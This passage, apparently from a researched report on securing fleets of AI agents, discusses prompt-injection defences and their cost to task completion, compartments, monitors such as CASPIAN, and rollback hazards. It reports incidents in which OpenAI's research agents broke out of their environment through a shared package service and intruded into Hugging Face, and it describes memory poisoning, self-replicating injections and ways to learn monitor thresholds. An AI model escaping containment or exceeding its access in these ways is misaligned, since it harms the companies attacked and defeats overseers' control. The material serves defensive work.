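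Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo hides this weakness because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change and take seven steps on average. In a typical task, a shopping site asks the agent to log in, and the agent has to fetch a code from the user's email. The table compares the share of tasks completed on each benchmark. DRIFT, one of the designs in the table, starts with a fixed plan and uses a model to judge departures from it.

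| Test | Design | Without it | With it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3, under attack | CaMeL | 84% | 77% | Narisetty and colleagues |
| Part of AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-7B, under attack | Progent | 45% | 27% | Narisetty and colleagues |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o, no attack | DRIFT | 53% | 30% | Li and colleagues |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o, no attack | Progent | 53% | 7% | Li and colleagues |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o, no attack | CaMeL | 53% | 0% | Li and colleagues |

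CaMeL scored zero with all four models in the main comparison. Progent also did badly, because it often assigned the wrong permissions when there were more than 30 tools to choose from. By the later steps, it had blocked almost everything useful.

Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan can't complete, so the zero is a fair warning about open-ended work but not an estimate for ordinary customers. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which rules out the usual way of handling an exception. Results for CaMeL vary even on AgentDojo. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports a score of only about 30% for CaMeL, calculated by multiplying the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks resisted.

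CaMeL reduces task completion less when it runs on stronger models. In a separate test of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. A planning model that better predicts the steps a task requires can write a plan that needs fewer changes.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared protected and unprotected agents unfairly. The unprotected agent in a benchmark acts freely, whereas many real products ask a person before each consequential action. In effect, the studies gave the unprotected agent unlimited approvals and the protected agent none. If both may ask for approval, the protected agent can finish many of the same tasks and needs to ask less often. This argument is convincing for companies that require approvals anyway, but it doesn't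 help those that have switched approvals off to save time.

How much usefulness an agent loses therefore depends on its job. An agent that matches invoices to orders follows much the same steps every day and would lose little under a fixed plan. An assistant that deals with whatever arrives would lose much more, so its owner has to choose between frequent approvals and more risk. Another danger, according to OpenAI, is that controls which obstruct legitimate work push employees towards tools that nobody supervises.

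### Official advice and current products

Government advice largely agrees with the engineers'. The guidance already described from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, and from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, favours limiting what an agent can do. Technical standards are less advanced. NIST and CAISI have started an initiative on standards for agents. OpenAI cites a proposal for how agents should prove their identity, but it is still an individual draft with no official status as an internet standard.

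Products have begun to include the stricter designs, mostly as options. In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, but developers have to switch it on. GitHub's tool server attaches labels only if the customer changes a setting. Microsoft says support in GitHub's command-line assistant is experimental and covers only some tools. GitHub's labels mark everything in a private code repository as trusted, which would include an attacker's text that an employee pasted there.

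Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the May release, says most agents in use rely on a warning in their instructions or a homemade list of permitted actions. Microsoft was promoting an alternative, but other companies' products also suggest weak protection by default. Anthropic's auto mode is optional, and AWS was slow to narrow the permissions of its default role. Customers who accept the defaults may therefore get much less protection than the published tests suggest.

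## Stopping failures from spreading and recovering from them

How many agents fail after the first one depends on which agents can write to each other, what keys and memories they share, and how quickly somebody notices. These are properties of the network that a company can design. It can lower the reproduction number by reducing contacts per day, the chance of transmission per contact, and the time until an infected agent is clean again. It can also reduce shared causes of failure.

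Researchers have tested some of the main measures on agents. Others come from older fields, where they have a longer record.

| Measure | What it lowers | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments | Contacts, shared causes | Network security; experiments on the shape of agent networks |
| Structured messages | Chance of transmission | Software engineering; laboratory tests of separate channels |
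| Rate and spending limits | Contacts, loss per agent | Computer networks and banking |
| Records of where memories came from | Chance of transmission, time until clean | Small laboratory tests on agents |
| Varied models and suppliers | Shared causes | Tests of correlated errors; simulated mixed fleets |
| Staged releases | Shared causes | Ordinary software |
| Automatic cut-offs | Time until clean | Stock exchanges |
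| Rollback | Time until clean | Databases; laboratory tests on agents, some of which went badly |

### Compartments

A compartment is a group of agents with its own credentials, memory and network connections. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and a thief steals one credential. If all the agents share that credential, the thief can reach all 1,000. Splitting the agents into 20 compartments of 50 limits the thief to 50 agents, unless the separation between some compartments fails.

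The barriers between compartments can fail separately or together. In the third row of the table, the thief has an independent 10% chance of getting into each of the other 19 compartments. In the last row, there is a 10% chance that a single flaw, such as an administrator role with access to every compartment, lets the thief into all 19.

| Design | Agents exposed on average | Chance that all 1,000 are exposed |
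|---|---|---|
| One shared credential | 1,000 | 100% |
| 20 compartments, walls hold | 50 | 0% |
| 20 compartments, walls fail separately | 145 | Practically 0% |
| 20 compartments, walls fail together | 145 | 10% |

The average is 50 + 950 × 0.1 = 145 in each of the last two rows, but only a flaw the walls share leaves the company with a serious risk of losing everything. Finding out what the walls have in common is therefore more urgent than strengthening any one of them.

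The table assumes that the thief attacks only from the first compartment. If he can also attack from every other compartment he opens, the reproduction number among compartments is 19 × 0.1 = 1.9, and he will probably reach most of them. The reproduction number would stay below one only if each wall failed less than about 5% of the time.

Using twenty credentials instead of one also gives a thief more targets. If each is as easy to steal as the single one was, compartments prevent the worst case but leave the average yearly loss unchanged. Usually, though, fewer agents hold each credential, so fewer can leak it. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of leaking its credential in a year, and a thief can't move between compartments, the average yearly loss falls from 632 agents to 49.

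After the outage in early July, OpenAI removed its test agents' shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw it knew about. But the agents still shared the package service, and they got out through a different flaw in it.

The default AgentCore roles that Unit 42 and Zenity criticised also did not isolate agents from one another. AWS's documentation now describes such automatically created roles as intended for development and testing, according to Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*. Companies that host agents for several clients can also set rules for who may call each agent, as AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* explains.

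Evidence on the best way to connect agents is mixed. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) cites a test in which agents that shared one pool of information were the most prone to cascades, while decentralised teams absorbed local errors. But in Xie and colleagues' experiment, a planted error spread to 98% of the agents in a mesh with no central hub. Removing the hub evidently doesn't stop errors from spreading if the agents still read each other's output freely.

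### Structured messages and limits

Structured messages lower the chance of transmission. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that sorts insurance claims passes on a claim number, a policy number, a date and an amount in fixed fields instead of a paragraph, and a field that accepts only a date can't carry a self-replicating injection. The one-paragraph warning that almost stopped mind viruses in the laboratory also lowers the chance of transmission.

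Fixed fields also expose ordinary mistakes. In another of their examples, a booking agent receives a paragraph that leaves out the departure airport, guesses, and books a flight from the wrong city. With a form, it would notice the empty field and ask for the airport. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which poor coordination between agents accounted for roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems.

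A format doesn't ensure that the content is true, and a single free-text field for comments can let attacks through again. In the closest test on agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues separated instructions from data. This stopped every attack they tried, but those attacks came from a fixed list.

Rate limits reduce contacts between agents. In the earlier example, limiting each assistant to 3 messages a day instead of 8 would lower the reproduction number from 2.4 to 0.9. The limit would do little where agents share a memory, because one entry can reach every agent that reads the memory.

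A spending limit caps the damage from each agent but does not slow the spread. The fleet needs a limit as well as each agent, because 1,000 hijacked agents that may each spend $100 a day could together spend $100,000 a day.

### Records of where a memory came from

To guard against false notes planted in an agent's memory, *MemLineage* proposes software that signs each entry to show who wrote it and records which earlier entries influenced it.

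A genuine signature doesn't make an entry trustworthy, because an agent may read a stranger's email about a supplier's new bank account and save a summary under its own name. The software therefore also estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each older entry influenced the new one. If every link's score in a chain back to an outside source exceeds a threshold, the software marks the new entry as untrusted. The agent can still read it, but the software refuses any sensitive action, such as a payment, that relies on it.

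In a scripted test without a real model, this design stopped all three kinds of memory attack, while signatures alone stopped one. The researchers also ran six banking attacks with a real model, and only one succeeded against an ordinary unprotected agent. When they deliberately made the set-up vulnerable, all six succeeded without the defence and none with it.

The threshold is a weak point because influence becomes harder to trace with each summary. In the paper's example, a threshold of 0.30 catches influence that has passed through one summary, but the threshold has to be lowered to 0.10 to catch it after five. But a lower threshold is likely to block more legitimate actions. The researchers left for future work the problem of attackers who probe the system to discover its threshold.

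Provenance is less useful for deciding what an agent should remember. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted false statements in an established memory benchmark. A content filter refused none of the 360 false memories, probably because a false fact can look just like a true one. Ranking memories by source as well as relevance was not usable at any setting, because the penalty on untrusted sources made useful outside entries almost impossible to retrieve.

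### Varied models and suppliers

Suppose each model has a 5% chance a year of a flaw that lets attackers hijack every agent running on it. A company that splits its agents equally between two models with independent flaws cuts its yearly chance of losing all of them from 5% to 0.25%. But its chance of losing at least half rises from 5% to 9.75%, and the average loss stays the same. Using two models therefore helps most if a company could survive losing half its agents but not all of them.

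The benefit is smaller than calculated here because real models' weaknesses are not independent, as seen in the tests of correlated errors. Adding a second model can even increase the spread if that model is easier to fool. In the earlier two-model example, the mixed fleet had a reproduction number of 1.76, compared with 0.32 for a fleet running only the more resistant model.

Reid and colleagues recommend using different models, especially where one model checks another's work. Each new supplier also brings its own packages and credentials, which attackers can try to compromise.

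### Staged releases and urgent fixes

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a file of new rules for detecting attacks. The rules referred to a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, so it read past the end of its data and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file affected about 8.5 million machines, including computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many could no longer start up, so staff had to repair them by hand.

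CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its security software, but it sent rule files to everyone at once. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the roughly 8.5 million machines that crashed, then waited two hours, only about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since started releasing rule files in stages.

A new model, a change to standing instructions or an update to a shared skill can disable a fleet of agents in the same way, so a company should test each change on a few agents first. This catches faults that appear quickly, but not a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered.

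Security can require the opposite, because attackers may exploit a known flaw while most agents wait for the fix. Suppose a fix for 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of disabling every agent that receives it. Sending it to all of them at once would disable 10 on average. Trying it on ten agents for a day first would lower that average to 0.1, but leave the other 990 vulnerable for the day. If attackers compromise 0.1% of vulnerable agents a day, they would compromise about one during the delay, so the trial is worthwhile, provided a disabled agent is about as bad as a compromised one. If they compromise 5% a day, they would compromise about 50, and the company should send the fix to every agent immediately.

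AWS (2026) describes a flaw in AgentCore's harness that let a caller run an agent's tools directly, without the model deciding to use them. By 31 July, AWS had changed its own servers to reject such requests, which protected all customers without requiring them to install anything. The change was narrow, which reduced the risk of breaking something else.

Delaying the installation of packages from outside suppliers can also improve security. A company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided the malicious releases of Nx and Cline, though it would need a way to make exceptions for urgent fixes.

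### Detecting spread and cutting it off

An attack can spread through messages that each look harmless. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, May 2026) therefore describes a monitor that analyzes the pattern of influence between agents instead of the wording of single messages.

After each turn, CASPIAN estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict another's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It does this separately for messages, shared memory, tools and the execution of programs, then combines the results in a matrix. The matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. CASPIAN tracks the gap between them:

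g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

In ordinary teamwork, the gap (g) stays large. When an attack spreads, influence grows and the gap shrinks. CASPIAN raises the alarm immediately if this pattern also changes abruptly or extends across several channels, and if the network contains a strong enough path for the attack. Otherwise, it monitors the network for about 1/g turns, or four turns when g is 0.25, to check whether the pattern persists.

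The researchers ran 727 scenarios, including 558 attacks, on each of four agent frameworks. At a setting where 5% of harmless runs caused a false alarm, CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks overall and 74% within five turns of the injection. The average delay between the first signs and confirmation ranged from 1.5 to 2.7 turns. On the AutoGen framework, CASPIAN caught 87% of attacks, while an AI model that read the full record afterwards caught 71%. When CASPIAN could observe only messages, it detected 61% of attacks overall.

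A false-alarm rate of 5% would be hard to manage. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, a company would get about 63 false alarms for every real one. Venkatesh and colleagues also did not test the monitor against attackers who adapt to avoid it. CASPIAN may be more useful for investigating a known problem, since it identified the agent where the attack began in 73% to 86% of the successful attacks it analysed.

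An alarm shortens an outbreak only if a person or system acts on it. An automatic cut-off, or circuit breaker, stops activity when a measurement crosses a limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall. False alarms are so common that stopping the whole fleet at every alarm could do more damage than the attacks. Reid and colleagues recommend graduated responses, from slowing agents to pausing the whole system. They also advise keeping the exact limits secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

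Security and reliability conflict here too. A cut-off that stops an attack also stops legitimate work, and an attacker who learns how to trigger it can shut the company down. One compromise is to suspend actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and let the agents keep reading and drafting.

### Why rollback is hard

Rollback restores an agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state from before the failure. It suits work inside a sandbox, where the software controls everything it has to restore. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's context and environment together but keeps information from the failed attempt so the agent can try something else.

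Rollback can make matters worse when an agent has already acted outside the sandbox, because the agent may repeat the action. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends Bob $500 with a random reference number, which the bank uses to recognise repeated requests. A service that Bob controls then returns a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again. Because the agent generates a new reference number, the bank treats the second payment as new, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

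In a simulation using the open model Qwen3-32B, a duplicate action occurred in all ten runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten runs without a restored checkpoint. Conventional programs can avoid this problem by repeating exactly the same request, but a model may write a slightly different request each time. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed a tool call would take effect exactly once.

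Rolling back an agent can also let it reuse a permission. For example, an employee could get a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, have the agent delete it, then rewind the agent to the moment after the approval and tell it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts at this succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but all attempts failed when the server also kept a list of used approvals.

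Zheng and colleagues propose logging irreversible actions and having a model compare each new request with the log after a restore. They have not built this system, and the model could make mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several recovery systems and concludes that none removes the need to check with the outside service what happened. An agent that gets no reply after sending a payment should therefore ask the bank whether the payment went through before trying again.

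Some actions can't be undone, so the company has to compensate for them, for example with a refund or a correction. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and state, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. It recommends linking every external action to the records that justified it. Anyone who discovers a false record could then list the payments and messages that need correcting.

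Shared memory makes recovery even harder, as Jing and colleagues also note. Suppose an agent saves a false account number on Monday, 20 others read it on Tuesday, and an employee notices on Wednesday. If the employee restores only the first agent to Sunday's checkpoint, copies of the number remain in the other agents' notes, and the first agent may read it again. Restoring all 21 agents would also erase legitimate work. Provenance records would help the employee find and delete only the affected entries, but only if the software had tracked every summary that passed the number on.

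### What companies changed after the incidents of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began to separate its research systems more strictly. High-risk code must now run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so a single failure should not let an agent escape. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can reach from there.

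OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to its technical report, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

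Responding within an hour would probably have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took nearly 13 hours to spread, but not against the agent that finished with AWS's decoy in under 13 minutes. OpenAI eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases.

OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Quarantining the model contained the habits it had learned in training, which rebuilding the package service could not do.

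Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the credentials it knew the intruders had taken, along with some others, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI with much of the work of detecting and analysing the intrusion. These accounts mostly describe the new controls and include little about how well they work.

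### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

A company can impose these measures on its own agents but not on its suppliers' or customers'. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and the open internet, where agents interact with unknown parties and no common authority governs them all.

Reid and colleagues describe a buyer in an online marketplace for businesses, a system with common rules. The buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000, then realises during several days of negotiation that the limit should be $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A second check before the agreement would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have let the buyer cancel.

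They also recommend giving every agent an identity that others can trace to a responsible organisation. Each participant would sign the log of its own agents' actions, so that investigators could combine the records after a failure. Companies need to agree on the meaning of structured messages as well as their format, because two companies may understand "deadline" or "authorised" differently. Researchers are still developing shared test environments to measure how well such controls work between companies.

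Existing security frameworks leave gaps. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 of them on how well they cover 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's scored highest, at 65.3%. This appears to be a percentage of the maximum score, not of the threats covered, since the paper also states that no framework covers most of any category of threats. An AI model drafted the list of threats and an expert then reviewed it, so the ranking depends on which threats made the list.

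On the open internet, there may be nobody to cancel a transaction or identify the other agent's owner. Reid and colleagues cite a study that recorded 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, the social network for agents. They advise companies to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. A company can restrict its agent to a narrow job, such as answering standard questions from customers, or decide not to deploy it on the open internet.
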